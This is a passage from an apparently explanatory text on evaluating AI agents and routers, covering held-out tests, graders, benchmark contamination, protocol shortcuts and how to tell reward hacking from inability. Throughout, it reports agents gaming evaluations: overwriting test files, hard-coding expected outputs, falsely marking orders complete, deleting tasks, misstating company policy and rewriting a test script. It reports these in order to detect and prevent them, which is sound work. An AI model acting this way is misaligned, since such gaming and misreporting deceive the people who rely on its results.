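For the account agent, the grader should compare the whole customer database before and after the run. Zhu and colleagues advise accepting every correct end state and including records that should stay the same, so that the grader also catches damage to those records. The correct end state should be complex enough that a trivial change cannot produce it by luck. If the database takes a moment to show new values, the grader has to wait for them, or it will fail correct work.

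An evaluation that checks only the final state can miss faults. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs and scored each judge by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. When a write had silently failed, a judge that compared states before and after scored a perfect 1.00, while two judges that read the full log scored below zero. But across all types of fault, the state-based judge scored only 0.08, because many left evidence only in the log.

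An agent can also reach the correct end state through bad procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench, depending on the model and setting, concealed a violation such as misstating company policy to the customer. GPT-5 judged these violations, so the figures depend on its accuracy. If the company cares what the agent tells customers, it should include this in its written outcomes. It also needs the log to count lookups, since a lookup does not change the record.

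Sadon and colleagues instead grade the changes an agent attempts. Their software blocks every write, stores its full content and grades it as if it had gone through. The company's data therefore stays identical for every run, and no mistake takes effect. In most tasks, however, the agent receives an error message it would not normally see, so the rest of the run may differ from live work.

### Four kinds of separation

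Keeping evaluation cases out of the training data prevents the system from passing by memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given one problem from HumanEval, a public set of programming exercises, answered it and then wrote out the following test problems in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the set. Deleting exact copies from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, discussions and synthetic examples can still point to the answers, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues. The two cases in a matched pair also have to go in the same set, training or evaluation, since training on one could reveal the other.

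Separate graders help keep the evaluation from repeating the training score's errors, such as accepting the agent's own report of a cancellation as proof. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, reduce this risk by counting only tool outputs and file contents as evidence. They also fix each checklist before scoring any run against it, and they use one model family to write the checklist and another to apply it. Using different families makes shared errors less likely, but two models can still make the same mistake.

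Separate access rights stop an agent from reading or changing the test. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could reach. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could list and overwrite the files without the password, and so score 100% without doing the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left correct answers in memory where the agent's program could find them. The account agent should therefore have the same permissions as in live use and no access to the planted-fault list, the grader or the results of earlier runs.

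Separate people, or rules written in advance, prevent developers from using the evaluation to choose the version it is supposed to judge. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot with the original code and data, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, and one method was using test data to choose between models. The researchers then gave the agents only training and validation data, had a separate agent run the final test, and had another audit the work. The auditors flagged no runs. The redesign took substantial human effort, and it also clarified the metrics and fixed the data splits, so separation may not explain all of the improvement.

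### How results leak back without a gradient

A team can keep every held-out case out of the training data and still fit its system to them by using their results to choose a checkpoint. Suppose it saves ten checkpoints, each of which would catch 160 of 200 faults on average. Chance moves each result by about 6 faults in either direction. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will catch about 169, and a team that picks it will report 84% for an agent whose true rate is 80%. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same cases, so the real inflation is smaller. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this kind of selection to repeated use of a validation set and says that it effectively contaminates a benchmark.

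Tuning λ against the held-out score can do more lasting damage, because it makes that score part of the proxy objective. Suppose the planted faults all concern shared names, and the team lowers λ until the agent catches enough of them. One λ rarely suits every check, so the penalty may still remove lookups that guard against notice-period faults, yet the agent would pass the evaluation.

Prompt edits are harder to object to because they often improve the service. Suppose an engineer reads a failed case in which the agent made a cancellation for the wrong Maria Lopez, and adds an instruction to open both records when two customers share a name. The agent then passes every case of that type. The company should keep the instruction, but those cases no longer show how the agent handles a fault that nobody has warned it about. Failed cases can also leak through bug reports, or through stored test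 runs that someone later mistakes for live traffic and adds to the training data.

The usual remedy is to make all these choices on a separate development set and show the team only a pass or fail on the held-out set. This slows repairs because engineers cannot read the failures they most want to understand. Each result still reveals a little about the held-out set, so repeated use gradually makes the evaluation less reliable.

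### Choosing the faults, the graders and what to disclose

Designers can create any number of synthetic faults with known answers, but these cover only the failures they thought of. Past incidents are realistic, but they are scarce, include only errors that somebody noticed, and may already have influenced the current prompt or training data. A sensible compromise is to start from an incident, change the names and details, and build a matching case without the fault.

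Results on planted faults may also overstate how well a system detects real ones. The judge built by Sanayei and colleagues detected 97% of injected faults. On real errors from one set of recorded runs, it found 73% of the marked locations and matched both location and type in 44%. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the results are a reason to keep some real incidents in the evaluation.

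Programmatic graders are cheap to run and consistent, but they need rules written for each task. Sadon and colleagues use code to grade every run, and a person reads each run it flags. This review removes false alarms but can't catch violations that the code misses. Model judges handle open-ended requirements better, if they are given the evidence. In tests by Sanayei and colleagues, a judge that read only the agent's final response flagged 51% of faulty runs and 68% of clean ones. With the full log, it flagged 84% of faulty runs and 13% of clean ones. Their own judge costs about 12 cents per criterion. Most of its disagreements with people came from reading a criterion more strictly than they did, so precise wording matters even with a good judge.

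The company should tell the agent its business rules, since an agent that does not know about notice periods may fail for lack of information. If the company also announces that it is testing lookups, it measures how the agent behaves when warned. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and recorded whether models used them. Explicitly forbidding such behaviour reduced it in all five models but did not eliminate it. A good result after a warning therefore does not show that the agent would behave the same way without one, or that the warning is enough.

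Keeping the test private also has drawbacks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) says that private benchmarks can reduce contamination but give their curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. Secrecy also hides mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that seven of the ten open-source benchmarks they examined had graders that could misjudge success. Outsiders could not have inspected those graders if they had been private. A company that keeps its 200 pairs secret should therefore pay someone outside the development team to check the cases and the grading code.

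## Shortcuts that held-out tasks share with the training tasks

An outside reviewer who checks cases one at a time can still miss a pattern they all share. Suppose one script builds both the training cases and the held-out cases for the account agent. When two customers share a name, the script always creates the right one first, and the lookup tool lists customers in order of creation. An agent that always opens the first record without comparing addresses will be right on both sets of cases, so the proxy-target gap stays near zero. On live requests, the right customer is sometimes listed second, and the agent changes the wrong account.

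The held-out cases fail to expose these shortcuts because the new tasks use the same protocol as the training tasks. The protocol is everything about how an evaluation presents its tasks, such as file layout, formatting, tool names and the order of results.

### Task-specific and benchmark-wide shortcuts

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of shortcut. A task-specific shortcut, such as recognising a question's ID and opening the document known to answer it, fails on new tasks, so the system improves more on the training tasks than on the held-out ones. A benchmark-wide shortcut uses a feature of the protocol that happens to point to the answer across all tasks but isn't needed to solve them, so it improves training and held-out scores alike.

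The paper studies harnesses, meaning the software around a model, including its instructions, memory, search rules and tool-handling code. Developers can have a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the harness, guided by benchmark scores, while the model stays fixed. The experiments involve no reinforcement learning, so they cannot show how often a trained router or agent picks up such shortcuts. But harness rewriting and reinforcement learning both keep whatever raises the score, and both can pass a held-out test in the same way.

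One of the benchmarks, OfficeQA, asks questions about 697 U.S. Treasury documents. Of its 246 questions, 58.1% mention a scale such as millions. In the documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come immediately before a table. Keeping track of units is good advice for any such document, but an instruction to read the line above the table works only as long as the documents keep this layout.

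### Splitting a gain into two parts

Changing the protocol can make tasks harder for any system, so a lower score afterwards is weak evidence of a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare the optimised system with the version it started from, under both protocols. The gain is

gain = score of the optimised system − score of the starting system

and it splits into

gain under the original protocol = surviving gain + lost gain

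The surviving gain is the optimised system's lead under a neutral protocol, in which the shortcut no longer helps. If switching to this protocol lowers both systems' scores by ten points, the lost gain is zero. The lost gain is negative when the switch increases the optimised system's lead.

### How CHASE looks for shortcuts

A designer would have to know every shortcut in advance to build a fully neutral protocol. Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution (CHASE), the method in *Bad Genius*, searches for shortcuts one at a time. It ran for three rounds in the OfficeQA experiment.

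A coding agent called the Proposer starts each round by reading the scores and logs from 49 questions and writing three new versions of the harness. CHASE keeps the version with the highest score, subject to limits that later rounds add. The first version it kept added an instruction for the model to track units and loosened the search so that a document could match on any word of a query. It gained 8.16 percentage points.

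A second coding agent, the Challenger, then tries to eliminate that gain. It reads logs from 49 other questions and proposes eight changes to the protocol, but it is not allowed to change the harness or the tasks.

Software checks every proposal before any model runs. The proposal must not change the question, the correct answer, the information in the documents, or the available tools and their limits. The scorer must give the same verdicts on a fixed set of right and wrong answers. The proposal may alter only what it declares, and its rules may not refer to particular questions or answers. Running it twice must give the same result, and undoing a reversible change must restore the original. CHASE tries two of the proposals that pass and picks the one that removes more of the gain.

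When a search tries many changes, some will look damaging by luck, so CHASE repeats the measurement on fresh questions. In a run on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the Challenger added a tag to every search result stating that its boundaries had moved by ten lines, although the text had not changed. This appeared to reduce the gain by 4.44 points, but on fresh questions the gain rose by 1.56 points, so CHASE discarded the change. In the next round, a tag stating a shift in the opposite direction reduced the gain by 9.78 points on fresh questions, more than the required 7.5, and CHASE kept it.

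CHASE archives confirmed changes and from then on rejects any harness that loses more than 5 points of gain under one of them. After the last round, it picks a final version, freezes it and certifies the result once on a set of questions kept sealed until then (76 for OfficeQA).

In the first OfficeQA round, the Challenger suspected that the new harness relied on units and notes being in their usual places. The software ran a simpler change, moving the text of each search result, unaltered, into a field with a different name. On the Proposer's 49 questions, this turned the harness's gain of 8.16 points into a loss of 5.10 points, and the change also hurt performance on fresh questions. Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well, which made no further difference. The harness was evidently sensitive to the format of search results, but the Challenger's explanation remains a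 guess.

The limit on lost gain can also reject the better system. In the second round, one candidate gained 15.31 points, of which 9.18 survived the archived change, but CHASE rejected it for losing 6.12. The version CHASE finally chose gained 4.08 points on the same questions, and none of that survived. These figures are noisy, with two runs on each of 49 questions, but the flaw doesn't depend on them, because a system with a small enough gain can lose all of it and still stay within the limit. An operator who borrows the method should also set a minimum for the surviving gain.

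### A benchmark with known shortcuts

Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark, to remove every planted shortcut and measure what was left. Each task is an arithmetic question with twelve ledger documents, two of which contain the necessary figures. In the original version, those two documents tend to have short file names, sit in shallow folders, rank early in searches, have the relevant record near the top and use a table layout. Each of these five features is present in seven out of eight documents that contain the figures. The neutral version balances all five features, so none helps to find the figures.

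| Harness | Original | Shortcuts removed | Original gain | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.89% | 15.22% | | |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 11.70 | 3.04 |
| Optimised with access to the neutral version | 83.01% | 32.69% | 1.12 | 17.47 |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | 5.29 | 23.08 |

(Results on 208 held-out tasks with three runs each. Gains are in percentage points over the unedited harness.)

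HarnessEvolve is a published method that screens each edit and uses held-out tasks to choose between versions. On new tasks in the original protocol, it beats CHASE by more than six points, so an operator with only an ordinary held-out test would choose it. About three quarters of its gain disappears when the shortcuts are removed. CHASE then leads by 20 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 25, even though its Challenger had no list of the planted features.

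This result is harder to interpret because the unedited harness, which nobody had optimised, falls from 81.89% in the original version to 15.22% in the neutral one. The neutral version is probably harder to search, and the model may favour early results and simple file names by habit. The agent can open files only six times per task and sees three of a document's six records each time, so reaching a record further down takes another call. The starting scores also leave 18 points of room for improvement in the original version and 85 in the neutral one. CHASE's lead in the neutral version is convincing, but its gain grew from 5 points to 23 partly because it had more room to improve.

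### What 21 software tasks can support

The same comparison on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, used 21 sealed tasks. The protocol change reformatted the task descriptions and reordered the fields in tool outputs. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE's fell only from 11.43 to 10.48. Each percentage is out of 105 runs, five per task.

| Harness | Solved, original protocol | Solved, changed protocol |
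|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 59 | 60 |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 |

HarnessEvolve's lead over the unedited harness shrank from nine runs to four. Each task contributes five runs, so one task that went from always solved to never solved could account for the whole loss. These data support the claim that CHASE improved on the unedited harness under the original protocol, since the 95% interval for that gain is 1.90 to 22.86 points. They are not enough to establish that HarnessEvolve's gain is fragile, or that CHASE's is more robust on software tasks in general.

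The comparison also favours CHASE because it chose its final harness subject to a limit on the loss under this same change, whereas HarnessEvolve did not consider the change in its selection. On OfficeQA, Zhu and colleagues reversed the order of table columns, a change that the search had not used. The CHASE harness and the unedited one both scored 67.11%, so the 0.88-point gain that CHASE had shown under the original protocol disappeared.

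Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee as well, but it needs far more tasks. For a system and an archive fixed in advance, the true loss under any archived change exceeds the largest measured loss by at most

√(8 × ln(4k / α) / n)

with probability at least 1 − α/2, where k is the number of protocols in the archive, counting the original, and n is the number of tasks. With two protocols and 95% confidence, 21 tasks give a margin of 129 points, which is useless. A margin of 5 points takes about 14,000 tasks. The formula covers the worst case, and ordinary statistical intervals are much narrower. To extend the guarantee to the fully neutral benchmark, the archived changes must together remove every shortcut, and an operator has no way to confirm that on a real benchmark.

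### The Evaluator Stress Test

A related method checks the grader. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, take a language model's answer, change it in ways that should not affect its quality, and see whether the score moves. They reformat each answer five times, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and reword or condense it five times while keeping the format. Automatic comparisons of meaning screen the rewrites. The test then computes

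G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

where each effect is the average fall in the score, and it flags the answer if G exceeds 0.6. In one of their examples, a good summary has a format effect of 0.08 and a content effect of 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the answer passes. Another answer, full of headings and repetition, has effects of 0.31 and −0.12. This gives a G of about 1.6, although the paper says that G lies between 0 and 1, so a user needs a separate rule for negative effects.

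The main result comes from simulated games and control tasks. Experts labeled 2,156 episodes and found gaming in 21.3% of them, or about 459. The detection method flagged about 375 of those (81.7% recall) and raised about 100 false alarms, so 78.4% of the episodes it flagged involved gaming (its precision).

These figures are weak evidence about the stress test because they measure a set of six detectors together. Two of the six compare the training reward with the true objective, which an operator usually cannot compute for every episode. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for six detectors on 2,156 episodes, without any test that perturbs format or content.

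The experiments with language models do measure the stress test alone. It found 76.4% of the gaming that depended on format, but only 11.7% to 18.3% of the cases in which a model flattered the user, invented citations or stated falsehoods with confidence, because reformatting leaves those tricks intact. A detector that tracked how well the judge's scores agreed with human ratings caught 67% to 71% of those cases. A skipped lookup belongs with the cases that the stress test misses, because reformatting a response doesn't correct a wrong account change.

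### Varying the protocol for a router and the account agent

Both ideas also apply to routers. An evaluator can test for reliance on prompt length by adding a 100-token email signature to every request. At the invented prices, reading the signature costs 0.048 cents more on the frontier model than on the small one, which raises the gain needed to justify escalation from 14.4 points to about 14.9. A router that follows its objective should change very few decisions. If a fifth of the requests move to a different model, the router is probably using length as a stand-in for difficulty.

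Topic labels are worth testing in a similar way because some routers send nearly every request from one source to the same model. The evaluator can shuffle labels such as "billing" and "technical" among the requests without changing the text. A random router at matched cost is a sensible baseline, since the shuffle may also change how much the learned router spends. If only the router sees the label, the evaluator can reuse stored answers from both models. Testing a signature requires new answers because it changes the text the models read.

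If a model judge grades the answers, the evaluator runs the stress test by reformatting the small model's answers and having the judge score them again. If bullet points alone raise the score, a router trained on that judge will send too many requests to whichever model uses bullet points most.

Suppose the company tests the account agent on 100 held-out cases. In each case, two customers have the same name, and the request includes an address that identifies the right one. The company runs both the agent from before training and the trained agent under five protocols. The numbers are again invented.

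| Protocol | Agent before training | Trained agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Longer requests | 57 | 86 | 29 |
| Topic labels shuffled | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Lookup tool renamed | 50 | 79 | 29 |
| Right record listed first half the time | 58 | 50 | −8 |

When the tool is renamed, the trained agent gets 11 fewer cases right and the earlier agent gets 10 fewer, so reliance on the name explains almost none of the gain from training. The company may still want to fix that weakness. Shuffling the labels removes half the gain, perhaps because the trained agent has learned to compare records only when it sees a certain label, like the agents described earlier that call a tool on the wrong cue. When the order of the records is changed, the trained agent does worse than the earlier one, because it has learned to take the first record, a shortcut introduced by the script that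 built the cases.

Each change needs checks like those CHASE runs. Moving the right record to a second page of results would force the agent to make another call, so a lower score could reflect the call limit. Both cases of a matched pair should receive the same change.

### Regularities that deployment shares

One objection is that a system should learn the conventions of the place where it works. If the live customer database lists the most likely customer first, using that order saves effort, and a test that scrambles the order penalizes the agent for doing something useful.

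Zhu and colleagues count a gain as legitimate if it relies on information the task requires, such as the contents of documents or what a tool does. For example, learning how a software project runs its tests is legitimate, but searching the project's history for the future commit that fixes the bug is a shortcut, which SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark, did not block. They also exempt anything that deployment guarantees, including the name and nesting of a field in a tool's output. Their own OfficeQA result is ambiguous by that standard, because the archived change altered field names and nesting, and a harness can legitimately depend on these if the search tool's supplier guarantees them.

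For each feature it varies, the company has to decide whether the live system guarantees that the feature will stay the same. Customers control the length of their requests, so the agent should cope with any length. The company controls the tool's name and can promise not to change it. The order of records is harder to judge, because the right customer may usually come first even though nothing guarantees it.

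In that case the company can estimate how the habit affects accuracy on live cases. The trained agent gets 90 out of 100 cases right when the right record always comes first and 50 when it comes first half the time, which implies 10 when it never does. The earlier agent gets 60, 58 and 56. If the right record comes first in a fraction p of live cases, the trained agent gets 10 + 80p cases right and the earlier one 56 + 4p, so the trained agent does better when p is above about 0.61. At p = 0.8, it gets about 15 more cases right than the earlier agent, half the gain measured in the original evaluation.

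The average does not show that the trained agent gets nine in ten cases wrong when the right customer is second on the list. These errors will affect the same customers every time they write. The company might keep the agent and require it to compare addresses whenever a lookup returns two names. If it accepts the behavior instead, it should record that the agent depends on the order of results, and repeat the test whenever the database supplier changes how the tool sorts them.

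## Telling gaming from inability, noise and changed traffic

The proxy-target gap is the difference between a system's training score and its score on the held-out target evaluation. A large gap means the training score overstates how well the system performs on the target. The cause may be proxy gaming, but it may also be a hard task, a broken tool or a bad grader.

The two results must be on the same scale. The account agent's training score subtracts a penalty for lookups, so the company leaves the penalty out and compares the share of requests that each grader marks correct. Suppose the agent looked up every record in the check-relevant slice before the company trained it with a lookup penalty, and none afterwards. The training grader detects one in five wrong changes.

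| Agent | Correct according to the training grader | Correct according to the held-out evaluation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cost training | 99.92% | 99.6% | 0.32 points |
| After cost training | 99.2% | 96.0% | 3.2 points |

(Requests in the slice only.)

Part of the gap existed from the start. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) subtracts the starting version's gap to isolate what optimisation added, which here is 2.88 points. Wahi also warns that the gap depends on how the developer scales the scores. A training grader that adds five points to every mark creates a five-point gap, but it still ranks all behaviour correctly, so training cannot exploit it. Tracking the two results separately is more informative. In one of Wahi's examples, a new prompt made a system use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's approval rate for the system's explanations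 rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

Even the added 2.88 points do not prove gaming. If the lookup tool had started returning blank records in the same week, an agent that still opened every record would have produced the same table.

### The same gap from manipulation and from honest failure

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, constructed three runs in which an agent behaves differently but the gap is the same. The agent has to reconcile six orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In the first run, it works through all six, makes mistakes in three and marks them all complete. In the second, it reconciles only three but marks all six complete. In the third, it reconciles three and deletes the other three from the list. Each run scores 100% with only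 half of the six orders reconciled correctly, so the gap is 50 points in all three.

To tell gaming from honest mistakes, Kezendirane undoes the suspicious action in the final state and recomputes the score. Restoring the deleted orders, or clearing completion marks that have no evidence behind them, lowers the score to 50%, while the run with honest mistakes stays at 100%. In 60 unscripted runs by a small model, 14 included an attempt at one of these manipulations, and 29 were honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress. Treating every such excess as gaming would have produced about two false alarms for each real case.

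The size of the gap between public and held-out accuracy is more informative than its sign. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents data-modelling tasks with optional shortcuts, such as public test rows that nearly duplicate training rows. On their classification task, the median gap was 25 points in runs that judges labelled as hacking and half a point in the other runs. But 69% of those other runs did worse on the held-out data, so a small positive gap is normal. The judges saw the held-out scores before they labelled the runs, which probably makes the two groups look more distinct than they are.

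### What hidden tests measure in coding agents

Coding agents provide the most evidence on hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents can run visible tests that each exercise one feature, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. Held-out tests combine the same features and add no requirements beyond the written specification. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

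Agents came close to passing all the visible tests, but the gap grew by about 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size. That figure describes the 90th percentile of runs, not a typical run, and the fit is loose (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. Two programs from one run show why exploits should be distinguished from other causes of the gap. An agent had to write a C compiler, and an early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of held-out ones. A later version instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, and passed 97% of visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Replacing the compiler with the table raised the proxy score but removed the ability it was meant to measure, which is proxy gaming whether or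 not anyone intended it.

In the other case, an agent wrote a database that handled each feature separately. It passed every visible test but only 35% of held-out ones, because the parts did not share information. Despite the 65-point gap, such a database is still better than the empty stubs the agent started from, so this is unfinished work, not gaming. A single gap cannot distinguish the two cases, so the evaluator also needs an earlier version to see whether the target improved as the proxy rose. Countdown-Code, a testbed for reward hacking, comes with a similar warning that failing hidden tests is not by itself evidence of hacking.

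Much of the gap in *SpecBench* probably reflects inability. Smaller models had larger gaps, as one would expect if combining features is hard. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work but had lacked a signal to do it. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks, so the agents probably lacked the ability in those cases. Harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score, so an operator who repeats this experiment should check the held-out score as well as the gap.

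A gap between visible and held-out scores can appear even in a system that nobody optimised against the visible tests. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of the visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones. Its developers had used a different test suite, which contained only valid programs and so could not reveal these errors.

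### What EvilGenie's detectors caught and missed

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared hidden tests with other ways of detecting gaming. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the remaining tests and the script that runs them, all of which it could read and edit. The researchers then ran the held-out tests, and a submission counted as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Software also checked for edits to the test files, and language models judged the submitted code. People reviewed what the detectors flagged.

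In the main comparison of OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, such as writing the expected answers into the code, and three were heuristics that worked on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed just one held-out test.

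| Detector | What it caught | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 known hacks | Missed 4 that passed both sets of tests and 3 that failed visible tests; flagged 4 honest failures |
| Watching for file edits | Gemini rewriting the test script | Also flagged Gemini for deleting the script after a correct solution; cannot detect answers written into the code |
| GPT-5 as judge | Every known hack on problems with sound tests | 1 false alarm on those problems; 2 misses and 2 false alarms on problems with faulty tests |

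(The judge's results cover only Codex and Claude Code.)

The held-out tests came from the same pool as the visible ones and had the same weaknesses, so three of Claude's heuristics passed both sets. The judge's record may be too favourable, because people did not systematically review submissions that every detector had passed.

A judge also has to recognise the behaviour as a problem. In Kezendirane's study, some scripted agents raised their completion rate by adding orders that were not part of the task. The more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 25 runs in a planned replication. A missing lookup is probably even harder to notice, because the log looks the same whether or not the lookup was needed.

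### Checking the grader and repeating the test

Suppose the company runs both versions of the account agent on 1,000 held-out requests from the slice, and failures rise from 4 to 40. The easiest next step is for a person to read the 40 failures. If most are correct changes, the grader is wrong and the company can stop looking for a fault in the agent.

A faulty grader can also lead an agent to game. Nine of the *EvilGenie* problems had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex wrote expected answers into its code on four of those nine problems, and on only one of the 145 problems with sound tests. When an honest solution cannot pass, gaming is weak evidence of what the agent would do under a sound grader.

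Repeating the test shows how much the results vary by chance. A rise from 4 to 40 failures is too large to be chance, but an agent that fails 4% of the time would show no failures in 13% of 50-request tests.

### Forcing the check

The most direct experiment is to make the agent perform the check it would have skipped. The company reruns the same 1,000 requests under the same conditions, except that its software blocks any account change until the agent has opened the customer's record.

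If the failure rate falls back to 0.4%, the lookup works, the agent can use it, and skipping it caused the extra failures. If the rate stays at 4.0%, the problem is either the lookup or how the agent uses it, and training the agent to look up more often would add lookups without reducing failures. A rate in between means that both contribute. At 1.3%, for example, skipping accounts for (4.0 − 1.3) / (4.0 − 0.4), or 75%, of the increase.

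In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this experiment in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. They saved the state at 1,036 decision points, made copies, and restricted the agent's next turn in each copy to one kind of action, such as asking the user, searching, or making a change it could not undo. The same unmodified agent then finished the task. The results show what would have happened after actions the agent did not choose, which ordinary logs do not record.

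A single forced run can be misleading. Liu and colleagues ran each action only once, and they show by counterexample that ranking actions by single runs can give a different order from ranking them by average result. The company should therefore compare failure rates over many requests rather than conclude from one rescued request that the lookup was necessary. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) estimates such effects for groups of tool calls, also in ToolSandbox. Adding a review before calls to one date-conversion tool raised the task score by an estimated 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). The paper proposes confirming such estimates in separate randomised trials with comparisons chosen in advance, which is sensible when one tool stands out among many.

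Forcing a lookup also gives the agent an extra turn to reason. *TACO* (2026) measures a tool call's value as the outcome after the call minus the outcome before it, and notes that this difference includes the effect of the extra reasoning that the result triggers. The company can control for this by forcing the agent to open an irrelevant record in a second set of runs. If failures drop by the same amount in those runs, the improvement came from the extra turn rather than the customer's record.

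If forcing the lookup does not help, the company should read what the tool returned. A blank or outdated record suggests a problem with the tool. If the record was correct, the agent probably ignored it, and the company can confirm this by pasting the record into the request. Such failures are common. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases in which one decisive record had been made unavailable. The agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs they completed. They called the affected tool in 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, so counting tool calls would have revealed almost none of these failures.

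### Running the earlier version on the same requests

A failure rate of 0.4% from last spring is a poor baseline if requests, tools or graders have changed since. The company should rerun the version from before cost training under the same conditions as the trained agent. If that version still fails on only 0.4% of requests, the task is possible and the lookup works. If the trained agent then fails on 4.0% even with a forced lookup, it may have lost the ability to use records because it rarely opened one during training.

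Running both versions on old and new requests helps to separate the effect of training from changed traffic.

| Cause | Earlier version, old requests | Earlier version, new requests | Trained agent, old requests | Trained agent, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training removed the lookup | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| New requests need information the record lacks | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
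| The agent relies on a cue that has disappeared | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| The lookup tool or the grader has broken | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

(Failures in the slice when the company runs all four combinations today.)

The third row fits the earlier example of an agent that looks up records only when a request mentions a "contract". Wang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in routers. If the mathematics questions in the training data are mostly hard, a router can learn, without any gaming, to send every mathematics question to a strong model, including trivial ones. It then wastes money when easy questions become common.

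A change in traffic can also change the overall error rate, even if the agent behaves the same on each kind of request. If the slice grows from 10% to 20% of requests and its failure rate stays at 0.4%, the overall error rate doubles from 0.04% to 0.08%. Reporting the slice's failure rate separately avoids this false alarm.

### Training a sibling without the cost term

Comparing the agent with its earlier version cannot show which part of training removed the lookups, because training with a lookup penalty also exposes the agent to new data and thousands of updates, any of which may have changed its behavior. To isolate the effect of the penalty, the comparison needs a sibling, a second agent that starts from the same earlier version and trains on the same data for the same number of steps, but with the penalty set to zero.

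| Sibling's failures in the slice | Rise due to the cost term | Rise due to the rest of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.6 points | 0 |
| 1.0% | 3.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 4.0% | 0 | 3.6 points |

(The cost-trained agent fails on 4.0% of requests and the earlier version on 0.4%.)

The outcome in the bottom row is a real possibility, since the video model in *ParaVT* stopped calling tools even though its reward did not penalize tool calls. In that case, lowering λ would not bring the lookups back. The experiment by Normann and colleagues gave the intermediate result, because held-out success also fell when they used the plain reward.

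A sibling model should differ in only one respect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that the later training as a whole contributed to the exploitation in this one model family, but it does not show which part of the reward was responsible. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so the company should train several siblings if it can afford to, perhaps with a smaller model.

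If forcing the lookup restores the 0.4% failure rate, the agent is skipping a check that works. If the sibling also fails at 0.4%, the cost term caused the agent to skip it. To call this proxy gaming, the company must also confirm that the training score rose. It did in the example, because the saved charges outweigh the few added errors that the training grader detects. If the training score had fallen too, the cause would be a failure of training, as it probably was for the xRouter version with the highest λ.

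### Comparing with a random policy at matched cost

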